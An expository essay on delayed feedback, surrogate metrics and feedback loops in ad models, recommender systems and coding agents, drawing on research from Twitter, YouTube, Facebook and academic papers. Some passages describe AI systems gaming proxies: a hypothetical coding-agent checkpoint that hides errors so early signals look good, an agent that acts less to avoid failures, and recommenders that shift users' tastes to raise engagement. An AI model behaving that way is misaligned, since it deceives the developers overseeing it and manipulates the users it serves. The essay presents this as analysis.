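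The exponential assumption is a weakness, though. If half of all conversions take more than a day, a single exponential curve puts less than 3% of them in the first hour and almost none after two weeks, but the true figures are 30% and 13%. Letting λ vary between ads helps, but Yasui and colleagues also found daily cycles, since people shop more at some hours than at others. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google (2021) note in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays also differ between advertisers and change over time. Yoshikawa and Imai's model learns the shape of the delays from the data, and it had the lowest log loss in both of their tests (0.3438 and 0.2575).

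### Twitter's false negatives

Twitter needed fresher data than most advertisers do. Its model predicted clicks on video ads, and a click may come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appears. Ktena and colleagues say that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging. Chapelle's method would have required Twitter to store repeated snapshots of ad showings that might still lead to a click, which would have been expensive.

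Twitter instead sends every showing to training immediately, labelled as a non-click. If the user clicks later, the system sends a second copy labelled as a click. With a true click rate of 10%, 1,000 showings produce 1,000 negative examples and 100 positive ones, so the model learns 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general it learns

b = p/(1 + p).

This hardly matters when clicks are rare, because 2% becomes 1.96%. But a click rate of one third becomes one quarter.

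Ktena and colleagues tested two corrections. The simpler one leaves training unchanged and converts the model's output b to a probability p = b/(1 − b), which turns 9.1% back into 10%. The other weights each training example, by 1 + p for a positive and (1 − p)(1 + p) for a negative. In the example, the 100 positives count as 110 and the 1,000 negatives as 990, so the model learns 10%. Nobody knows the true p in advance, so the system uses the model's current prediction. The researchers proved that the average update still moves the prediction towards the true rate.

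For the offline test, Twitter trained a neural network on 668 million examples from four days and tested it on the following day, allowing up to nine hours for clicks to arrive. Without a correction, the network's log loss was 7.8% lower than that of always predicting the average click rate. It was 12.1% lower with Chapelle's method and about 13.5% lower with each of Twitter's two corrections.

In the live test, each correction ran for a week on 1% of Twitter's traffic. Weighting the examples raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% and the click rate by 23%, compared with no correction. Converting the output produced nearly the same gains. A third method, which scored just as well offline, became unstable after two days of live training. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) says the company put the weighted version into production.

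A 55% gain seems surprisingly large for such a simple correction. It was probably that large because the clicks Twitter was predicting weren't rare. Ktena and colleagues don't give the click rate, but their scores are consistent with a rate of around a third. The uncorrected model would underestimate that rate by a quarter. The test ignored advertisers' budgets. In normal operation, advertisers whose ads appear more often use up their budgets sooner, so the company-wide gain was probably smaller. On Criteo's data, neither correction clearly beat the uncorrected model.

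### Later corrections

Yasui and colleagues corrected for delay by weighting each click according to its age. They set aside the last week of data, check which conversions arrived during that week, and use the result to estimate the probability that a conversion has been seen by a given time. For the ad with a two-day average delay, 39% of eventual purchases arrive in the first day. Among day-old clicks, each one with a purchase therefore counts 1/0.39, or about 2.5 times, and each one without a purchase counts 0.94 times. The method is similar to inverse propensity scoring, but uses the probability of having seen the outcome instead of the probability of having chosen the ad. On Criteo's data it had a log loss of 0.3928, 1.5% lower than Chapelle's method, and training took about two hours instead of 140.

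In a two-week live test on one advertising campaign, conversions rose by 31% compared with a model that ignored the delay, but spending rose by 28%, and the cost per conversion didn't change significantly. Correcting for the delay raised the system's estimates, so the system bid more and won more ad slots. In offline tests on two other campaigns, which counted only conversions within one or three days of the click, the correction brought no significant gain.

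Several later methods try to train as quickly as Twitter's system but with more accurate labels. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* balances waiting for accurate labels against training on fresh data, and corrects the remaining errors with weights. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) noticed that a system like Twitter's counts buyers twice and other people only once, which distorts the mix of people in the data. Their method sends confirmed non-purchases to training a second time too. In Alibaba's display advertising, this raised conversion rates by more than 6% in several settings. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (2022) estimates how likely each apparent non-purchase is to become a purchase later, then weights the examples accordingly.

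### Early signs of slow outcomes

All of these methods rely on some conversions arriving early. But a company that wants to know how a change affects sales over a year won't see any final outcomes in a two-week test, so it has to predict them from something it can measure sooner. For purchases, *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems* uses what people do after they click, on the grounds that this behaviour already gives some indication of whether they will buy.

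In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a general method, the surrogate index. It starts with older data that contains both early signs S and the final outcome Y, and uses this data to learn the average outcome for each combination of signs:

index(s) = E[Y | S = s].

In a new experiment, the researcher records only the early signs and calculates the index for each person. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the group that got the change minus the control group's average.

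The key assumption is that the change affects the final outcome only through the early signs, so people with the same signs have the same expected outcome whichever version they got. The link between signs and outcomes must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment records would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

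In 2023, Netflix checked the method against 200 of its past A/B tests, using the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect after 63 days. The predictions and the actual 63-day results agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. The index was a fairly safe way to make early decisions at Netflix, but it missed roughly a fifth to a third of the versions that turned out to be clear improvements after 63 days. It used early readings of the same measure the company wanted to predict, which makes the key assumption easier to believe than if it had used unrelated measures.

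### Code that someone later reverts

A programmer may accept an agent's edit within minutes and revert it three weeks later, when a bug appears. Chapelle's advertising model does not allow for this kind of reversal. In that model, an apparent failure can turn into a success when a conversion arrives late. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists among the model's assumptions that a conversion can never be undone.

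The closest parallel in advertising is a purchase that the customer returns. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with two successive delays, from click to purchase and from purchase to refund. It introduces a public dataset with a timestamp for each event, so researchers can follow how a label changes over time.

A developer can also use Chapelle's model in reverse, with the revert as the delayed event. Suppose users eventually revert 10% of accepted edits, after 14 days on average. In the first five hours, about the length of Cursor's training cycle, only 1.5% of those reverts have happened. A naive model would estimate a revert rate of 0.15% instead of 10%. Chapelle's model would correct for the delay, and would also estimate a 3.9% chance that an edit still in place after two weeks will later be reverted.

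But time is a poor measure of how well code has been tested. An edit to a payment page that thousands of people use gets more testing in an hour than an edit to an unused report gets in a year. Counting how often the code has run would probably be better. Programmers also delete good code, for example when a company drops a feature, so a developer needs to know why an edit disappeared as well as when.

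A more serious problem is that the agent changes while its developer waits. A purchase that arrives after 14 days is still useful for training a click model, because the person was responding to the ad and the ad may still be running. But a revert after 14 days is feedback on steps chosen by a checkpoint about 67 training cycles old, and training the current model on it directly would need very noisy off-policy corrections. Twitter's shortcut doesn't help either. Its formula can correct a biased probability, but no such formula removes the effect of rewarding an agent for work that later failed.

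It therefore seems more sensible to use late reverts to train a critic, which can score new trajectories immediately. This applies the surrogate index to training. The invented numbers below show how this approach could be used to compare two checkpoints after one day. The last column comes from older edits.

| First-day result | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Still in place after two months |
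|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, no correction | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Accepted, then corrected | 20% | 15% | 70% |
| Rejected | 30% | 25% | 0% |

The index predicts that 61.5% of the old checkpoint's edits will last, and 67.5% of the new one's. But suppose the new checkpoint has learned to hide errors instead of fixing them, so that its code looks clean on the first day but only 85% of its uncorrected edits last two months. Then only 61.5% of all its edits last, the same as for the old checkpoint, and the predicted gain of six percentage points does not exist.

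Training makes this kind of failure more likely because it rewards the agent for anything that raises the index, including changes that stop the early signs from predicting whether the code will last. The developer therefore can't fully replace the slow outcome with a fast one. Somebody has to keep comparing the predictions with what happened to the code weeks later, and retrain the critic when the two diverge.

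### One outcome for hundreds of steps

A late purchase is a label for one decision, showing the ad, so the system can correct the matching prediction when the label arrives. A revert may be the only feedback on an agent's trajectory of 200 steps. A delay model can estimate how likely the revert is, but not which of those steps caused it. Finding the cause would be just as hard if the revert came the moment the agent finished. The problem is likely to grow, since Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks.

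The simplest training methods, including GRPO, give every step the same credit. If a 200-step task fails, every step becomes less likely, including the 199 that may have been fine. Over enough tasks the errors average out, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But each outcome contains little information about any single step, and agents get few outcomes, so they learn slowly this way.

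A critic can divide the credit among an agent's steps by predicting the final outcome after each one. Suppose the predicted chance that the work will last is 60% at the start, 65% after the agent reads the failing test, and 35% after it edits a shared configuration file. Reading the test then gets a credit of 5 points, and the edit gets -30. The credits for all the steps, plus the last change when the outcome arrives, add up to the difference between the outcome and the first prediction, so no credit is counted twice.

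These scores can be wrong for individual steps. If the agent opens a log file and discovers that the bug is much harder than it looked, the critic's prediction falls, even though opening the file was the right step. Such errors average out over many similar tasks, but only if the critic predicts well, and a critic trained on only a few late reverts may predict poorly.

People can also judge individual steps. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on human ratings of each step in solutions to maths problems, and another only on whether the final answers were right. When each model picked the best of many solutions, the one trained on step ratings chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the other. Ratings like these would be harder to collect for a coding agent, because the effect of a step often depends on a large codebase that the rater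 doesn't know.

Other researchers replace the ratings with repeated trials. VinePPO, a 2024 method from Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, restarts a language model from points partway through its solution and checks how often it succeeds from each one. If 7 of 10 new attempts succeed from just before an edit and only 2 of 10 succeed from just after it, the edit was probably a mistake. GiGPO, a 2025 method from Lang Feng and colleagues, avoids some of this work by comparing what the agent did next in attempts at the same task that pass through the same situation. It outperformed GRPO on simulated household and shopping tasks.

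Both methods need several attempts at one task and an outcome that a program can check quickly. A developer could meet the first condition by rebuilding a user's project in a sandbox, with permission, and letting the agent try again. The second condition is harder to meet because a sandbox can't show whether a team would have reverted the edit three weeks later. The developer would have to score each attempt with a critic's prediction, which has all the weaknesses of an early substitute for the real outcome.

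A code revert helps locate a mistake in a way that a missing purchase doesn't, because it shows exactly which lines the user removed. The developer can then trace those lines to the steps that wrote them. If a user keeps eleven of the agent's files and reverts the twelfth, most of the blame probably belongs to the steps that changed that file. Tracing works less well when the agent's mistake was an omission. If the agent broke the payment page because it never opened the file that explained the tax rules, the developer can trace the reverted lines to the edit, but the trajectory contains no step for reading that file.

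## Models that shape their own training data

A correct label can still mislead a developer if the model's earlier behaviour determined which labels exist. In a feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the data it next trains on. There are three kinds of feedback loop, and a video site that keeps recommending knitting videos to one person could have all three.

In the selection loop, the model's recommendations determine which outcomes it is trained on. If the site never recommends a woodworking video to a user, the model gets no data on whether that user would have watched one. In the preference loop, the model's recommendations change what people want. After a month of knitting videos, a user may come to like knitting more. In the supply loop, the model's outputs influence the training data of other models or its own successors. Video makers may notice that knitting does well and film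 more of it, so other sites' models train on a larger supply of knitting videos.

If the selection loop has led a model to misjudge people, more varied data can correct it. In the preference loop, people have changed to fit the model's predictions, so the model may be perfectly accurate, and measuring its accuracy won't show that it has changed them.

### One lucky click

A small simulation illustrates the selection loop. A music site has two equally good songs, and 10% of visitors click on whichever song the site shows them. Each song starts with one click. At each visit, the site picks a song at random, with a probability equal to that song's share of all clicks so far. By luck, the first new click goes to song A. The site now shows A on two thirds of visits, so the next click has a two-thirds chance of going to A as well.

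Probability theorists call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, the chance that A's share of clicks settles below x is exactly x².

| Song A's final share of clicks | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| More than 90% | 19% |
| 50% to 90% | 56% |
| 10% to 50% | 24% |
| Less than 10% | 1% |

A finishes ahead in three quarters of the runs, although it is no better than B. More data doesn't correct the mistake. As clicks build up, A's share settles, so the misleading result looks more reliable.

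Both songs have a click rate of 10% in the log, so dividing clicks by showings, or weighting clicks by propensities, would reveal that they are equally good. But this works only while the site still shows B sometimes, as it would with a bandit method.

Real listeners behave somewhat like this. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which 14,341 people could download 48 songs by little-known bands. Many participants were in separate groups, each of which saw only its own download counts. One song, "Lockdown", came first in one group and 40th in another. Still, the best songs, as judged by people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

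Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect such influence in existing data. They treated the recorded ratings as the sum of people's true ratings and the recommender's contribution, then tried to separate the two. Their method correctly gave a higher influence score to the version of the music experiment with stronger social influence (0.15) than to the weaker version (0.11). Netflix scored 0.27, and datasets from the film site MovieLens scored 0.28 to 0.38. But the method assumes that the recommender's effect is fairly small compared with people's own tastes, so it would be least reliable where the recommender's effect dominates.

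### Retraining makes users more alike

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the selection loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user picked one item per round, based on how good the items looked and where they stood in the list. The tenth item had to look 6.3 times as good as the first to be picked. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds. Others started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90, on data that their own recommendations had influenced.

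Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They then measured each pair's overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had picked divided by the number that at least one had picked. If two people have each picked 20 items, with 10 in common, the index is 10/30, or 33%. Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same users would have had under ideal recommendations.

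When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one had this effect, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued their items. Users who got less value generally showed more of this excess similarity, which suggests that people with unusual tastes may lose most. Ranking items by popularity made randomly paired users the most alike.

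The simulation kept users' tastes fixed, so a company that saw their choices converge in this way would be wrong to conclude that they now wanted the same things. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence made users' choices less alike and gave users more value. The simulation is small and assumes a strong position effect, though the results held for other versions of that effect.

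### When interests drift

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, added the preference loop. Their model gives a person an interest μ_t(a) in each item a at time t, which is positive for things the person likes and negative for things they dislike. If the system shows the item, the person clicks with probability σ(μ_t(a)), the same function that Google's click model used. The result then changes the interest:

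μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) after a click, and μ_t(a) − δ(a) after no click.

In the simulation, δ(a) differs between items and lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Say someone's interest in knitting videos starts at 1, which means a 73% chance of a click, and δ is 0.01. Clicks are more common than non-clicks, so the interest tends to rise. After 100 showings the chance of a click is typically about 83%, and after 500 it is about 99%. An interest that started at −1 would tend to fall just as fast.

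Jiang and colleagues measure the total change as the distance between a person's current and original interests:

‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² ),

where the sum runs over all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to pass every limit sooner or later, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if it grows without limit and never comes back. For an item that the system keeps showing, the conditions for weak degeneracy are mild. It is roughly enough that an interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising, and one below it some chance of falling.

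Not every person fits these conditions. Without randomness, the model simplifies to μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. The interest's distance from its balance point doubles every 70 showings if k is 0.01, and halves about as often if k is −0.01, so that the interest settles down. A negative k could describe someone who gets bored with knitting after enough videos. The recommender affects only how fast an interest drifts, so the outcome depends heavily on how people respond to repetition.

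### Why accuracy can speed up the drift

A recommender that knows a person's interests exactly will show the items they like best. The person clicks on most of them, likes them even more and sees them again. A less accurate recommender spreads its recommendations over more items, so each interest changes more slowly.

Jiang and colleagues simulated recommenders that picked five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Users' interests drifted slowest under random choice, faster under Thompson sampling or a UCB method, and faster still under a recommender that was given those interests exactly. They drifted fastest under a recommender that was given the rate at which each item's appeal grew and picked the items with the highest rates. In this model, that strategy also gets the most clicks in the long run.

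Exploring by adding a little noise to the accurate recommender's rankings made interests drift faster, because the noise sometimes brought up items whose appeal grew faster than that of the current favourites. With more noise, the drift slowed again. If the pool of items is fixed, even purely random choice only delays degeneracy, because every item keeps coming back.

A growing pool lets the recommender limit how often it shows each item. Random choice and the UCB method, which tries every new item first, largely stopped the drift when the pool grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow steadily, by five items a round. But the two recommenders with exact knowledge caused degeneracy at every growth rate, because they kept showing the same few items. New items help only if the recommender shows them, so the paper recommends continual random exploration together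 with a growing pool.

These results depend on a drift that the researchers built into the simulated person. They note that nobody can observe interests directly, and that their model treats items as unrelated. The distance also keeps growing after behaviour has almost stopped changing. An interest of 5 already gives a 99.3% chance of a click, so a rise to 50 barely changes behaviour.

### The incentive to make people predictable

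*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Whether it learns to change them depends partly on the training method.

They tested this with a simple game. In each round, an agent can "cooperate", which loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round, or "defect", which has neither effect. Cooperating stands for any action that changes the world now for a later benefit, such as making a reader more predictable. The agent trains only on the current round's reward, so it should learn to defect, and with a basic training method it almost always did.

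The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, especially in large populations. Copies that had been cooperating were already benefiting from it at the time of selection, so they tended to survive. Even without this selection, a short-sighted reward isn't a complete safeguard. Q-learning, another standard method, led to 80–90% cooperation in three of five runs. Moving the agents between copies of the game, so that they couldn't benefit from their own investments, largely removed the effect.

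In a simulated news site, readers were programmed to grow more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and to come back less often if it served them badly. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. Moving recommenders between copies of the site didn't limit these changes well in this experiment. Because the changes were built into the simulation, the results show only that population-based training can amplify them.

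Companies select in a similar way whenever they test several versions of a system for a few weeks and keep the one with the best results. Even if each version trains only on immediate clicks, the comparison favours versions that change users in lasting ways that produce more clicks.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders optimized for long-term engagement. An induced preference shift is a change in what people want caused by the recommender's choices. Carroll and colleagues judge such shifts by how much people would have valued the recommended items with their original tastes, and with the "natural" tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

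The simulated users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, which created an incentive for the recommender to shift users toward those tastes. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, as measured by each of the three standards.

| | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted recommender | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term recommender | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
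| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items would have had no value to users with their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less, so choosing by engagement alone would favor the recommender that changed users most. The penalty made the recommendations much better by the other two standards but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%.

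A company can't read people's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict tastes from 7,500 records of past choices. Recommenders trained on this model came out in the right order, although the model made the unpenalized one look less harmful than it was. The researchers say that they designed the simulation so that the incentive to manipulate exists, and that real settings may not have it. The penalty may also punish harmless changes, since a person who learns to enjoy opera has moved away from their original tastes too. (Evidence that language models learn to manipulate simulated users came later.)

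### Filter bubbles in the field

Apart from the music experiment and the analysis of real ratings, these results come from theory or simulated people. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 real news articles but simulated the readers, who quickly saw more extreme articles and became more radical.

Experiments with real people have mostly found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are good evidence against a strong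 immediate effect but weak evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in users' feeds. This changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing people's exposure to hostility has a measurable effect, while changing the mix of political views they see often does little. They also warn that the effects may have been larger than usual at the height of an election campaign.

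The longest of these experiments found larger effects, but only from turning the algorithm on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users in 2023 to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that, among the 4,965 participants, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans favour. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties or which party people identified with, according to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*.

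The difference probably arose because people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and continued to follow them after the algorithm was turned off. This is the clearest field evidence here of a system that changes its own future data, since the accounts people follow help determine what they see later. The algorithm moved people towards conservative positions on average, rather than giving each person more of what they already believed, so the result isn't evidence of a filter bubble in the usual sense. It also comes from a minority of the participants, since 76% were already using the algorithmic feed, according to La Nación. That left about 1,200 who could switch to it, and people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users.

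### What the experiments could have missed

Turning off an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little political effect when researchers switched users to a chronological feed, but Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm had already shaped users' views. The X experiment makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it for Meta's platforms.

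Slow changes are also hard to detect. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party identity may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues, so an experiment lasting several weeks could miss the change.

A more basic problem is that these experiments assign individuals to groups, while two of the loops act through a model and a supply of posts that everyone shares. A model retrained on everyone's clicks affects both groups, as in A/B tests whose arms share a training log, so comparing the groups can't measure the effect of retraining. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also teaches posters what will spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Even a person with a chronological feed reads posts by people who write for the algorithm. To measure these effects, researchers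 would have to compare whole communities, each with its own model and its own supply of posts.

Researchers can audit a recommender with automated accounts instead of volunteers. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a YouTube audit that used 100,000 such accounts and found filter bubbles, especially for accounts that behaved like right-leaning users. Another study, however, found that YouTube steered people towards moderate videos. Automated accounts can show what a recommender offers, but not whether it changes people's tastes, because the accounts have none.

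Independent researchers also rarely get to change the recommender. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own recommendation systems for real users. This could allow longer tests of all three loops. The evidence so far is enough to reject the idea that a few partisan videos radicalize most people, but it can't rule out slow changes across a whole platform.

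### Tasks that users stop delegating

Users select much of an agent's training data by choosing which tasks to give it. A programmer who has seen an agent ruin two database changes may make the third by hand, and the agent then gets no more data on the kind of task it most needs to practise.

The table gives an invented example in which an agent succeeds at 80% of web tasks and 30% of database tasks, and never improves. After each failure, there is a 50% chance that the user stops delegating that kind of task.

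| | Web tasks | Database tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 800 | 200 | 70% |
| After five rounds of failures | 472 | 23 | 78% |

Overall success rises by eight points only because the hard tasks have disappeared. A developer who watched only that number would think training was working. Success rates for each kind of task would show no improvement, and counts of each kind would show that the hard tasks were gone.

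In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The same reaction may remove enough hard tasks to harm an agent's training, but this is a conjecture. The closest of the models above is Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers came back less often after bad recommendations. Their work also suggests that a developer who keeps whichever checkpoint has the highest acceptance rate after a month may favour one that drives difficult tasks away.

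The usual remedies for the selection loop don't work well here. A recommender can show a neglected song to a few people, but an agent can't make anyone hand over a database. Propensity weights can't replace tasks that never arrive. Developers do have one option that recommender companies lack, which is to build practice tasks of the missing kind. A program can often check whether a database change worked, whereas no program can check whether a stranger would have liked a song. (An agent can also avoid difficult outcomes by acting less, as Cursor's Composer did when its rate of edits fell.)

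### Code and requests that the agent has shaped

An agent that works on a project for months will read code and notes that it wrote earlier. If the agent's developer trains on that project, this earlier output also becomes training data. This feedback loop follows directly from how people use agents, but it is less clear whether the loop makes them worse.

When a model shapes its own training data, rare techniques can disappear from it. If 1% of files use an unusual but valuable technique, a random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A model trained only on that sample wouldn't learn the technique, and neither would a successor trained only on that model's output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Keeping a tenth of the original human-written data greatly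 reduced the damage. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models didn't collapse if each generation's text was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

Those experiments show the effect in a laboratory, but extending the finding to coding agents is conjecture. Code usually goes through tests and human review, so the code that passes should be better than the agent's average output. This protection is weaker if the agent also wrote the tests, or if nobody read the code. A developer can reduce the risk by recording which files an agent wrote and keeping enough human-written code in the training data.

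Users may also adapt their requests. Someone who learns that an agent loses track of long instructions might split each job into small pieces, and the agent's training data would then contain few long instructions. A new checkpoint that handled long instructions well might show no advantage with experienced users, because they would have stopped writing them. This is a preference loop only if people come to want small jobs. If they still want to hand over the whole job, it is a selection loop that hides their preference. Both versions are conjectures for coding agents, but a developer could look for them by comparing the requests of new and long-standing users who do similar work.

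## Clicks, watch time and other stand-ins for what users want

Even without feedback loops, clicks and viewing time are only proxies for how much a video was worth to the viewer. A proxy can correlate strongly with that value across thousands of videos and still lead the system to recommend the wrong one.

### Two knitting videos

Suppose a site can recommend one of two videos to knitters. One is a teaser called "The stitch that experts hide", which contains almost nothing useful. The other is a plain lesson on picking up a dropped stitch. The table gives invented results for 1,000 showings of each.

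| | Clicks | Minutes watched | Viewers who say it was worth their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser | 120 | 120 | 12 |
| Lesson | 60 | 480 | 42 |

A system that maximizes clicks picks the teaser, although the lesson satisfies more than three times as many people. Clicks may still be a good proxy for value across the whole site. A knitter would neither click on nor enjoy most videos, so clicks and value rise together. But the system chooses among the few videos with the highest click rates, and among those, clicks may depend more on the title's appeal than on the content.

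A simple model shows how much value a system can lose when it chooses videos by their clicks. In the model, each video's click score is V + E, where V is its value and E is the pull of its title, and the two are independent with equal variance. The score's correlation with value is then 0.71, which is high for a measure of human behaviour. The top scorer out of 1,000 videos has a value that is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the most valuable of the 1,000 averages 3.2 above it. Choosing by click score therefore does much better than choosing at random, but loses nearly 30% of the possible gain.

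The problem is milder when the videos stay the same. Once video makers learn what the system rewards, they can work on the title instead of the content, and the score can rise while the value to users falls. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

### YouTube's changes of target

In 2011 YouTube trained its recommendations to maximize clicks. Views surged, but people often hopped quickly from one video to the next. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge, gave the example of someone looking for footage of a fight who would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. The system counted clicks like this as successes even though the viewer was disappointed.

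On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20%, while just as many people visited and watch time rose. YouTube later extended the change to its search results, with the same effect of "less clicking, more watching". In the knitting example, a system with this target would choose the lesson, which gets 480 minutes of watch time against 120 for the alternative.

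Creators adapted at once. According to a YouTube post that year, some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might not work, because it was optimizing the length of a person's whole viewing session. One creator of misleading videos told Goodrow that he could no longer pay his mortgage. The new target suited YouTube as well as the viewers it had been frustrating, because longer sessions gave the company more chances to show ads.

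Watch time can also favor videos that most viewers don't think were worth watching. A third video in the example, a compilation of knitting disasters, gets 80 clicks and holds people for 15 minutes each, but only 16 of them think it was worth their time. With 1,200 minutes of watch time, it ranks well above the lesson. YouTube later acknowledged the problem, saying that people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and that it didn't want them to regret doing so.

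YouTube's remedy was a survey that asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos that the viewer rates four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". If satisfied viewers watch for as long as everyone else, the lesson now has 336 valued minutes (42 × 8), the compilation 240 and the teaser 12. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone's ratings and tests it on answers held back from training. This test can't show whether people who ignore surveys feel the same as those who answer them. YouTube also learns from behaviour, and Tubefilter (2021) reports that YouTube's systems allow for people who are satisfied after watching only a small part of a video.

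Even an honest five-star rating may not be enough to justify recommending a video. Someone can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube uses human evaluators to identify misleading content and demotes it whatever its ratings. YouTube had earlier demoted sensational tabloid content, and it reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on such content. This suggests that content which attracts attention today can reduce viewing later. YouTube now says its algorithm has two goals, to help people find videos they want to watch and to promote "long-term viewer satisfaction".

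### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Facebook was concerned that people were spending too much time watching and not enough talking, and it announced that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and worried that users might eventually leave.

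Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions". Its internal points system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, then applied multipliers based on how the people knew each other. Angry comments earned as many points as kind ones, so an argument could outscore a popular photo. Before multipliers, a photo with 300 likes and five significant comments would score 450, while an argument with 20 likes and 60 significant comments would score 1,820.

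The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and daily user numbers mostly improved in tests. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users told Facebook in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had become worse.

Publishers and political parties noticed that divisive and negative posts spread. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He pointed to a divisive post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from 50% to 80%. These sources had their own interests. BuzzFeed, for example, had lost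 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own researchers reached a similar conclusion about political content and news.

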